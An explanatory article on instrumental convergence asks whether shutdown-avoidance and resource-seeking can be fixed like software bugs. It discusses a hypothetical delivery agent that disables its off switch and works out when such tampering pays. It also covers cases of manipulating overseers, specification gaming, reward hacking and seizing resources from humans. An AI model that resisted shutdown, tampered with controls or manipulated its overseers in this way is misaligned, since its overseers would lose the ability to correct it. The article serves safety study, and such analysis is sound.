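# Can instrumental goals be removed like software bugs? The structural and Goodhart-style arguments

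## Agents, final goals and instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For someone saving money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal, and the house may in turn be a means to comfort or family life. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety adopted this old distinction because a few instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, look useful for almost any task. A machine that pursued these goals hard enough could come into conflict with the people who run it.

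Two kinds of argument cast doubt on whether developers can remove behaviour such as resisting shutdown the way they fix a software bug, by locating the fault and correcting it. According to structural arguments, instrumental goals arise from goal-directedness itself, so there would be no separate fault to locate. According to Goodhart-style arguments, the measures that designers use to train and check their systems tend to become less reliable when systems are optimised against them.

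Both arguments are about goal-directed systems, or agents. Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist who started much of this discussion, defined an agent as a system that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He gave this definition in a 2008 conference talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It applies whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

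### The usual list

Omohundro's earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), named four "drives" that he expected in self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The better-known version, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), adds drives to protect the system's goals from modification and its measure of success from corruption. By a drive he meant a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So he allowed that drives could be counteracted, and he wrote the paper to urge careful design. In the talk, though, he already doubted that simple barriers would hold, and compared trying to stop a capable system from improving itself to whacking moles.

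The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, he pointed out, although filing them serves many human aims. He listed five convergent instrumental goals and attached conditions to each.

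| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | Where Bostrom expects it to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can still act for its goal | The final goal does not reach into the future, or a duplicate can carry on |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) | A later self with the same goal will go on serving it | Others can read the agent's goals and reward a change, or storing the goal costs too much |
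| Cognitive enhancement (self-improvement) | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice is available, or learning costs more than it brings |
| Technological perfection | The same inputs yield more | Development costs more than the technology is worth to the agent |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing time serve nearly any plan | Gathering them is expensive, or rivals already hold them |

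Short statements of the thesis tend to leave out the last column, which is important for whether instrumental goals can be removed. Each entry describes a circumstance in which the instrumental reason weakens, and in most of them the final goal can stay the same. An engineer can try to create these circumstances.

Bostrom's thesis also conflates two claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that some things would be useful for many goals, and the second is that many agents will in fact pursue those things. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with a lot of what he wants, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments about catastrophe need a further claim about how far agents will go. The term "instrumental convergence" is best kept for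 the first claim, which is the weakest. Hardly anyone disputes that claim, but people disagree about how much follows from it.

### The Markov decision process

Much of the more exact work on these questions uses the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

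- a set of states *S*, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition rule *T*, which gives the probability of each next state for any present state and action;
- a reward *r*, a number that the agent receives at each step;
- a discount factor *γ* (gamma), usually between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, whatever path led there. A policy, written *π*, is a rule for choosing: for every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. Over time the agent collects

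*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

and an optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as any policy can. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value; with *γ* = 0.99, for about 0.90; with *γ* = 0, only the immediate reward counts at all. The discount factor is therefore one way to set an agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead the consequences that it takes into account reach.

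In this model, the reward represents the final goal, and none of the five parts represents instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is a state that gives little or no reward itself but lets the agent go on to collect more than it otherwise could. Alexander Turner and colleagues used this model to prove the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the best-known attempt to formalize the convergence thesis.

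*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid to a goal square, one square at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run. Another version had no door but still contained the key. The key served no purpose there, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Fetching the key was instrumental in the first grid and closer to a distraction in the second, and an observer who saw only the walk to the key could not have told which it was.

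The choice of states matters as much as the reward. Omohundro's favourite illustration is a chess robot. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He condensed this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) and complained that clever people kept rejecting it. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), published by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, is one such rejection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its makers defined, so the program could never arrive at a strategy outside it. That is right for a program whose states are board positions, because no board position contains an off switch. The objection fails once the states include the machine the program runs on, a reply that the 2018 piece also raises. Whether a structural argument applies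 to a given system therefore depends partly on what that system can represent and affect.

Another weakness of the reward is that designers can seldom write down what they want, so they reward a measurable proxy instead. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

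### Whether a system has a goal at all

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it takes for a system to have a goal, and some doubt that the question has an objective answer.

Goals are too easy to attribute. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The same problem arises formally in reinforcement learning, where a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. To say that a system *meaningfully* has a goal, an observer needs some further principle, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

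A popular candidate comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. They first suppose that the mouse optimises for cheese, and work out what behaviour to expect at every level of competence, from random to perfect, with as few other assumptions as possible. Then they take the level that best predicts the real mouse and ask how much better it does than a coin toss. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that unfailingly runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, which the authors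 accept: its record with cheese is no accident either.)

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject the idea that such a number measures a property of the mouse. One of their weaker objections is that in a grid without cheese, random wandering becomes indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their measure gives zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. A more serious objection is that if a second mouse competes for the cheese, each animal's best move depends on its guess about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Another is that the goal can be described more or less specifically, as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. A description with one more condition may fit the behaviour so far just as well as the original.

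They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different internal arrangements can produce the same pursuit. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This second classifier did no better than chance. That seems to be weak evidence about agents, because sorting points into two groups involves no sequence of actions with later consequences, and raw weights are an unpromising place to look. Arghal and colleagues instead read their model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, and recovered a coarse map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with that map. But they concede that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals, and their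 result comes from one model in a toy world.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well an observer's model fits the system it describes. One can accept this and still use the word "goal". They are open to treating goals as a practical heuristic, provided that users state their assumptions. On this reading, a final goal is what a system's behaviour is best described as maximising, which implies nothing about desire or experience. Such a description is useful when it predicts what the system will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. For example, if a wall appears in a system's path, the description "it heads for the goal square" predicts a detour, while "it repeats the same eight moves" predicts a collision.

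The structural arguments apply to a system only to the extent that it fits the description of an agent with goals, including in situations that involve shutdown or resources. Thorstad notes that many arguments for the convergence thesis assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, and that this may not be obvious. The conclusion may not apply to a system that fits the description badly, or fits it only inside a narrow task.

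### An invented example: ten parcels

An invented case will make the later arguments easier to compare. An agent has ten parcels to deliver, one after another. It earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and nothing for anything else. After the fifth parcel, an operator may switch the agent off. If it is switched off, it makes no more deliveries.

Modelling the example as an MDP requires states that record how many parcels the agent has delivered and whether it is still running. The final goal is to deliver parcels. The reward does not depend on the switch or on whether the agent is running, so staying on can matter only as a means of delivering parcels.

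The problem of granularity also arises here. The agent's behaviour through the first five parcels fits two descriptions equally well: that it maximises parcels delivered, and that it maximises parcels delivered for as long as the operator wants it running. Only what the agent does about the switch can show which description is right.

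## How instrumental goals differ from bugs and specification errors

Suppose that the delivery agent finishes its fifth parcel and then disables the switch. Its developers can look for the cause in several places, because a trained system's behaviour is the last of four stages. The designers start with an intention and turn it into a specification, which in reinforcement learning is mainly a reward. Training on the specification gives the system a learned goal, which leads to behaviour in whatever circumstances the system meets.

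Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a similar sequence of wishes, blueprint and behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They infer a system's goal from its behaviour, so their sequence has no separate step for the learned goal. It helps to distinguish the learned goal from behaviour here, because the same goal can lead to very different behaviour in different surroundings.

Specification errors, bugs and goal misgeneralisation each occur at one step between what the designers want and what the system does. In a specification error, the designers write down something other than what they want. In a bug, the specification is right but the code doesn't follow it. If the faulty code computes the reward, the bug also distorts the learned goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right and the code computes it correctly, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the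 same reward in training.

An instrumental goal can appear even when there is no error in the specification, the code or the training. It follows from the learned goal and facts about the world, such as the fact that somebody may press the off switch. This suggests testing whether a supposed fault causes a behaviour by fixing only that fault and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

### A sign error

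A programmer types a minus sign by mistake, so each delivery earns the agent −1. The agent leaves all ten parcels at the depot because zero is the best total it can get. This behavior is due to a bug, so when the programmer corrects the sign, the agent delivers the parcels.

Correcting the sign also gives the agent a reason to disable the switch. While the sign was wrong, the agent gained nothing by staying on, because it was not going to deliver anything either way. Once the sign is right, a shutdown after the fifth parcel would prevent five more deliveries.

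*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug of this kind in a project that trained language models on human ratings. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language, and with both signs flipped the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. Nothing was wrong with the instructions or the ratings, and restoring the sign fixed the problem.

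### A reward for scans

Now suppose the code is correct, but the designers reward the agent for each parcel it *scans* as delivered, because scans are easy to count. The agent scans all ten parcels at the depot and does not deliver them. A programmer would find no fault in the code, but the false scans stop if the designers reward confirmed deliveries instead.

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better specification would also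 require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that designers can easily miss one of these conditions.

The language-model project with the flipped sign had a specification error too. The researchers told their raters to penalise inaccurate and repetitive summaries, but did not tell them to penalise copying. One model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising online posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Correcting the sign would not fix this. A penalty for copying might, but it could also make the summaries less accurate, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged 29 of 30 of the copying model's news summaries accurate, against 19 of 30 for a model that paraphrased. They also doubted that the missing instruction fully explained the copying. The raters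 preferred the copied summaries even to ones written by people, perhaps because copies are quick to check.

A failure can be both a bug and a specification error. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulator, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They also count this as misspecification, because the designers had assumed that the simulated physics was sound. The repair test gives the same result either way, because fixing the simulator stops the sliding.

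In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to classify specification errors. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents of various sizes on each faulty reward, then scored them on the true reward.

| Type of error | What is wrong with the reward | Traffic example | Cases where the true reward fell |
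|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance | Hard acceleration, and so carbon emissions, counts for too little against commuting time | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept | Average speed replaces average commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | It measures over too small an area or period | The city monitors speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets | 1 of 1 |

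The reward for scans is an ontological error. So is the reward in the best-known result of Pan and colleagues, where an agent controlled a car joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car never arrived. In four of the five harmful cases, the change came suddenly as the agents grew. These were small agents in simulators, and nine cases are too few to rank the types by danger. Some researchers go further and call the exploitation of rewards itself structural. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, says it is "not just a simple bug".

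### A goal that only matched in training

CoinRun is a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as skilfully as before. The reward was correct throughout, since an agent received it only for getting the coin. The repair is to train on more varied levels. The more the coin's position varied in training, the less often the agents ran past it.

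Another experiment, by Shah and colleagues, happens to show how a misgeneralised goal differs from an instrumental one. An agent in a small grid earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Collecting shields is therefore an instrumental goal while monsters are present. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then ran them for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

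The agents trained on longer episodes pursued shields as a means and stopped when shields were no longer useful. The agents trained on short episodes pursued shields at least partly for their own sake, and training on longer episodes fixed this.

### The switch

Finally, suppose that the code is correct and that the designers want exactly what the agent has learned to pursue, which is deliveries. There is a one-in-five chance that the operator will switch the agent off after the fifth parcel; otherwise it will deliver ten. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it will make nine deliveries on average. If it can disable the switch without losing any deliveries, it will make ten, so it disables the switch.

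The developers check the code, the reward and the training, and find nothing to repair. If they rebuilt the agent from scratch to the same specification, the new agent would disable the switch too. The behavior does depend on the circumstances, however. With only five parcels to deliver, an agent with the same goal would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

The test is harder to run on a real system than on a hypothetical one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a specification error and misgeneralisation can occur together, so behaviour that survives one repair may come from another fault that nobody has found yet. An instrumental goal can also serve a goal that is itself mistaken. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that has learned to seek clicks on the "merge" button, which people use to accept its code, and that steals money to bribe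 them into clicking. If its developers corrected that goal, the assistant would have no reason to steal, so the stealing would pass the test for a fault even though it was only a means to get clicks. Nobody has a reliable way to read a language model's goals, so developers who retrain a model cannot be sure which fault or goal they have corrected.

### Would a complete specification mention the switch?

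An obvious objection is that the designers wanted both deliveries and the ability to stop the agent. If the reward left out the ability to stop it, the agent's disabling of the switch results from a specification error.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took this line in a 2019 argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, available online as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell had described a toy MDP in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button is part of the optimal solution, however small the human's chance of intervening. LeCun did not dispute the calculation, but he thought nobody competent would build such a robot, because simple safeguard terms in the objective would prevent the behaviour.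 He compared worrying about robots without such terms to worrying about cars without brakes.

He is right about the parcels. The specification in the example is correct only on the assumption that the designers care about nothing but deliveries, and no real designer is like that. But by that reasoning, any behaviour that people regret counts as a specification error, because a specification that covered everything they care about would have ruled it out. The objection therefore works only if someone can write such a specification.

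Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that this is routinely impossible, drawing on a long literature about contracts. A complete contract would settle what each party owes in every possible state of the world, but real contracts leave gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out rotten. People fail to foresee some circumstances and consider others not worth the cost of drafting. Courts could not verify some conditions, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare to rewards that nobody knows how to implement. They accept that some misspecification is due to carelessness, but think the rest would remain however careful the designers were. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the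 argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

This is a good argument against complete specifications. It is weaker against a safeguard for one particular switch, because the designers know about the switch and can mention it. It is still hard to define what respecting the switch involves, since an agent could leave it untouched and talk the operator out of using it.

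LeCun also proposed that designers keep a way of adding new terms to the objective when unforeseen behaviour turns up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) similarly recommends changing incentives as the agent's behaviour and the state of the world change. This works as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the changes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a robot that predicts a new reward may withhold information to keep the old one. Keeping the old reward is then an instrumental goal that obstructs repair of the specification. LeCun's example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both points are fair, but Facebook's software presumably did not plan to avoid correction, so we can learn little from the case about systems that do.

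A much better specification might not remove the incentive either. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent whose final goal is human welfare, correctly specified. This goal rules out killing everyone, but not manipulating the few people who can override the agent so that they never do. These people are a small part of the population, so manipulating them only slightly reduces the sum of everyone's welfare. Clark's argument is theoretical and explicitly assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, so it does not cover agents that are unsure of their goals. One could also object that people value being in charge, so welfare in Clark's sense was not the complete goal. If so, even a specification far more careful than a count of parcels omits the same thing.

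Even with a complete specification, an agent would still have instrumental goals. A delivery robot that respects its off switch exactly as its operator wishes must still seek a charged battery, a passable road and the right address, or it will deliver nothing. The specification would remove only the harmful ways of pursuing these goals.

### Not a bug, but perhaps removable

An agent can therefore have an instrumental goal without pursuing it harmfully. Clark lists several ways an agent could lower the chance of being overridden. It could remove the people able to override it, but it could also comply with their wishes, make itself indispensable or influence their decisions, and the choice depends on the downsides of each option. The delivery agent could lower its chance of a shutdown by being punctual and careful, so that the operator never wants to stop it. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist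 who sided with LeCun in 2019, objected to Russell that attacking humans is a poor strategy for a robot that is not all-powerful, because they will retaliate. If he is right, the robot still has a reason to avoid being shut down, but violence is no longer the best way to do so.

A behaviour that isn't a bug need not be permanent, because "bug" describes where a behaviour comes from, not how hard it is to remove. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that instrumental goals cannot be eliminated the way software bugs can "because they are not bugs", yet also suggests shortening planning horizons to weaken them. Misgeneralisation is not a bug in this sense either, and wider training reduces it.

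Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the term "patch-resistant" to problems that tend to reappear elsewhere after a simple fix, but adds that such problems may still be solvable. In the monster grid, the agents with longer training stopped seeking shields because the monsters had gone; nobody had corrected their code or reward. LeCun similarly argued that once Russell's robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on, and its owner can turn it off.

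## How means follow from ends

The delivery agent gave up nothing by disabling its switch, which made the choice too easy. Suppose instead that disabling the switch takes enough time to lose the agent half a delivery. We can calculate whether it should still do so.

With a 0.2 chance of a shutdown after the fifth parcel, leaving the switch alone yields 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 deliveries on average. Disabling the switch yields 9.5, so the agent still does better by disabling it.

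More generally, let *V* be the value still to come if the agent keeps running, and suppose that some option lowers the chance of a shutdown by *d* at a cost of *c*. The option adds *d* × *V* to the expected total and subtracts *c*, so it pays whenever

*d* × *V* > *c*.

Here *d* × *V* is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is more than 0.5. The same condition would apply to an agent that proves theorems, with *V* and *c* counted in theorems instead of parcels. This is the simplest reason to expect agents with very different final goals to share the instrumental goal of staying on.

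If the agent instead has 100 parcels, with the possible shutdown after the fiftieth, leaving the switch alone yields 90 deliveries and disabling it yields 99.5. The goal, the switch and the operator's habits are the same, but the gain from disabling the switch has grown from 0.5 to 9.5 deliveries. With only two parcels left, the agent would leave the switch alone, because disabling it would lose 0.5 deliveries and save only 0.4.

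The kind of drawback matters too. The agent loses the same amount from a delay however long the job is, but a risk of punishment is a bigger drawback when the agent has more to lose. Suppose that disabling the switch takes no time, but one time in ten the operator notices and immediately scraps the agent.

| Job | Leave the switch alone | Disable it, losing half a delivery | Disable it, with a one-in-ten risk of scrapping |
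|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parcels | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 parcels | 90 | 99.5 | 95 |

If the operator caught the agent more than one time in five, tampering would never be worthwhile for the agent, no matter how many parcels remained. Zador appeals to a similar deterrent when he objects to Russell that humans will retaliate against a robot that attacks them. His objection is good as long as the humans are likely to notice and able to respond.

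### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation applies only to an agent with a goal about outcomes. The delivery agent's total depends on which parcels arrive, so a shutdown that stops deliveries lowers it. An agent that only imitates a human courier step by step has no such total to protect.

It also needs a horizon that extends past the possible shutdown. If the agent counts only the next two deliveries, *V* is 2 even when fifty parcels are waiting, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

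The agent must also be able to do something about the shutdown, and know that it can. Clark, who derives a similar result for human override in general, says that the agent has an incentive if some worthwhile action is available and only "a regret" if none is. If the switch is behind a door that the agent can't open, the expected loss of one parcel remains, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show it. If the agent later gets a key, it may start tampering with the switch even though its goal hasn't changed. Good behaviour while the door is locked is therefore poor evidence that the incentive has gone.

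For the agent to tamper, it must also place too little value on obeying the operator. Suppose it counts disobedience as a loss of 0.6 parcels. It obeys in the ten-parcel job, where tampering gains only 0.5, but disobeys in the hundred-parcel job, where tampering gains 9.5. A fixed penalty for disobedience has to exceed the gain from tampering in the biggest job the agent will ever get. The agent must also learn nothing from the operator's decision. If the operator stops it only when the road ahead has flooded, a shutdown prevents few deliveries or none.

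Clark adds technical premises that let a single expected value summarize the agent's situation. One is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The argument doesn't cover agents with gaps in their preferences, and one proposal for keeping agents easy to shut down deliberately creates such gaps.

Clark also concedes that a direction without a magnitude is enough to identify an incentive but not to predict what the agent will do. We can know that *d* × *V* is positive without knowing *c* or the agent's other reasons for acting.

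### Taking resources from a region

The usual list of instrumental goals includes resource acquisition as well as survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled resource acquisition in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, particularly to answer people who thought a powerful machine would leave humans alone if it had no interest in them.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it assigns there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. "Resources" covers anything that makes further actions possible, including technology. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

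The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. It then acts there only for the sake of other regions. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that yields new resources and never leaves the agent with fewer than it put in. Solar panels roughly fit the description, since they take energy to make and later generate at least that much.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch. If the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region, because the agent has no reason not to. A stronger theorem covers cases in which the resources are useful. Let *u* be the highest total value the agent can reach elsewhere without them. If the cheap lunch provides enough resources for a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere, *every* optimal plan takes resources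 from the region. If the agent cares a little about the region, so that its best and worst states differ in value by Δ, the result still holds whenever the plan elsewhere scores more than *u* + Δ.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world whose regions are rows of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. At the end, each 1 earns the agent points equal to its region's weight. A case with two rows of three bits can be worked out by hand. The agent's own row has weight 1 and reads 000. The other row reads 101, a pattern the people who live there like.

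If the agent leaves the people's row alone, its best score is 1, which it gets by burning one of its own bits to flip another. If the people's row has weight 0, the agent burns all three of their bits, flips all three of its own and scores 3. With a weight of 0.4, it still burns their bits, because sparing them would score only 1.8. With a weight of 2, it stops burning their bits but changes 101 to 111, because it values 1s and not the pattern. The people lose what they wanted in all three cases, even though in the last the agent gives their row more weight than its own.

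The model also implies that an agent would trade with us only as long as trade brought it more than taking by force. Space contains far more energy than the Earth, but the agent can use both, so anyone who expects it to leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, because a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

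In "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The results depend mostly on how a "cheap lunch" is defined. If people defend their region, and overcoming the defence would use more resources than the region yields, there is no cheap lunch and the theorems do not apply. The model also assumes the agent has unlimited patience, since only the final state counts and the agent decides when to stop.

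Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits of their model. The agent in effect knows the laws of its universe and finds the best plan in it, which no real system can do. It also stands outside the universe, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely, for example by having the agent lose all its useful actions if a region enters a certain state. Other agents appear only as parts of the environment whose behaviour the agent can predict.

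They conclude that designers can avoid the result either by not building powerful agents that maximise, or by finding a goal that gives the agent the right incentives towards the places where people live. Neither approach involves finding and correcting a fault in the agent.

### Fourie's Aristotelian argument

Fourie reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics. In a paper he revised in January 2026, he asks what kind of thing an instrumental goal is and takes his answer from Aristotle.

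Aristotle separated natural things from artefacts. An acorn grows into an oak because of its own nature. A wooden bed burns because wood burns, but nothing in the wood is directed towards sleep. The bed has that purpose because a carpenter built it for sleeping and people use it that way. Fourie classes AI systems as complicated artefacts, whose ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them. He can therefore discuss a system's ends without supposing that it has desires.

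Fourie's main tool is Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be the case if some end is to be achieved. Wood need not be level, but a wooden structure that somebody is to sleep on must be stable, roughly horizontal and of a suitable size. Similarly, once people impose an end on an AI system and the system pursues it for long enough in a particular environment, certain conditions become necessary for success. Fourie's example is a system whose training rewards long-range planning and which then runs where resources are scarce. It may need to acquire resources to succeed, even though no designer asked it to. He counts this as the ordinary working of an artefact, not a malfunction.

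Unintended requirements arise more easily in AI systems than in beds because AI systems have many layers. Chips are the material for computing infrastructure, which is the material for models, which are the material for services inside institutions. People may impose different ends at each layer, and these ends can combine to require something that nobody specified.

In Fourie's account, instrumental goals of this kind are structural, while others are accidental, like the meeting in Aristotle's story of a man who goes to market for vegetables and runs into someone who owes him money. Each had a reason to be there, but neither had planned the meeting. Similarly, a harmless request may combine with one of the system's abilities in a way that nobody foresaw, or two separately deployed systems may interact in a way that neither system's designers prepared for. The result can look like the pursuit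 of an instrumental goal even though it doesn't follow from the imposed end.

Fourie concludes that developers cannot remove structural or accidental instrumental goals as they would a software bug. Structural goals follow from the end, the time horizon and the environment together, while accidental ones arise from crossings that nobody can fully predict. Developers should therefore manage instrumental goals by shaping ends, constraints and environments so that whatever the system needs to do stays compatible with human oversight.

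The argument about structural goals is sound, but it doesn't show that these goals "cannot be stopped". If a goal is necessary only because of a particular end, planning horizon and environment, changing one of them enough removes the necessity. Fourie accepts this, since his proposals for management consist of such changes, including shorter planning horizons. In the parcel example, an operator who assigns five parcels at a time removes the reason to disable the switch. The operator has arguably eliminated that instrumental goal for those jobs, though not by correcting an error.

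The argument about accidental goals is weaker, because a problem can be a bug even if nobody could have predicted it. Two programs may each work correctly and still corrupt a file when they write to it at the same moment. Programmers can't predict every such collision in a large system, but they call these collisions bugs and fix the ones they find.

Knowing what an end requires also doesn't tell us what a system will do. A bed must be level, but a carpenter has to make it level. The delivery agent must stay on to make ten deliveries, but it doesn't have to disable the switch, because four times out of five the operator would leave the agent running anyway. The agent tampers with the switch because it compares its options and takes the one with the higher expected total. Fourie mentions optimisation as a source of the robust tendencies, so he could accept this addition to his account. But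 then the inequality, with all its premises, explains most of the tampering, while hypothetical necessity explains why the same requirements keep turning up.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means are useful for many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future in an existential catastrophe.

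All three claims have a counterpart in the delivery example. Staying on is useful because it raises the expected total from 9 parcels to 10. The agent pursues it only if what it must give up to do so matters less to it than one parcel. The claim that the agent would harm the operator in order to stay on also assumes that the harm matters less to it than one parcel.

Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs an equally strong argument. He examines an argument from misalignment, which holds that developers will deploy agents whose goals differ from what people want, and that such agents would seize power. He replies that a difference in goals is not enough, since an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. For the argument to work, an agent must either give far too little weight to the harm of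 disempowering people (making *c* in the inequality much too small) or value its other goals so highly that they outweigh that harm (making *V* enormous).

Thorstad grants that faulty rewards and misgeneralisation will cause some misalignment, but doubts that they will cause this much. He points out that the standard examples involve simple agents with crude goals, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls "far from the best", to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

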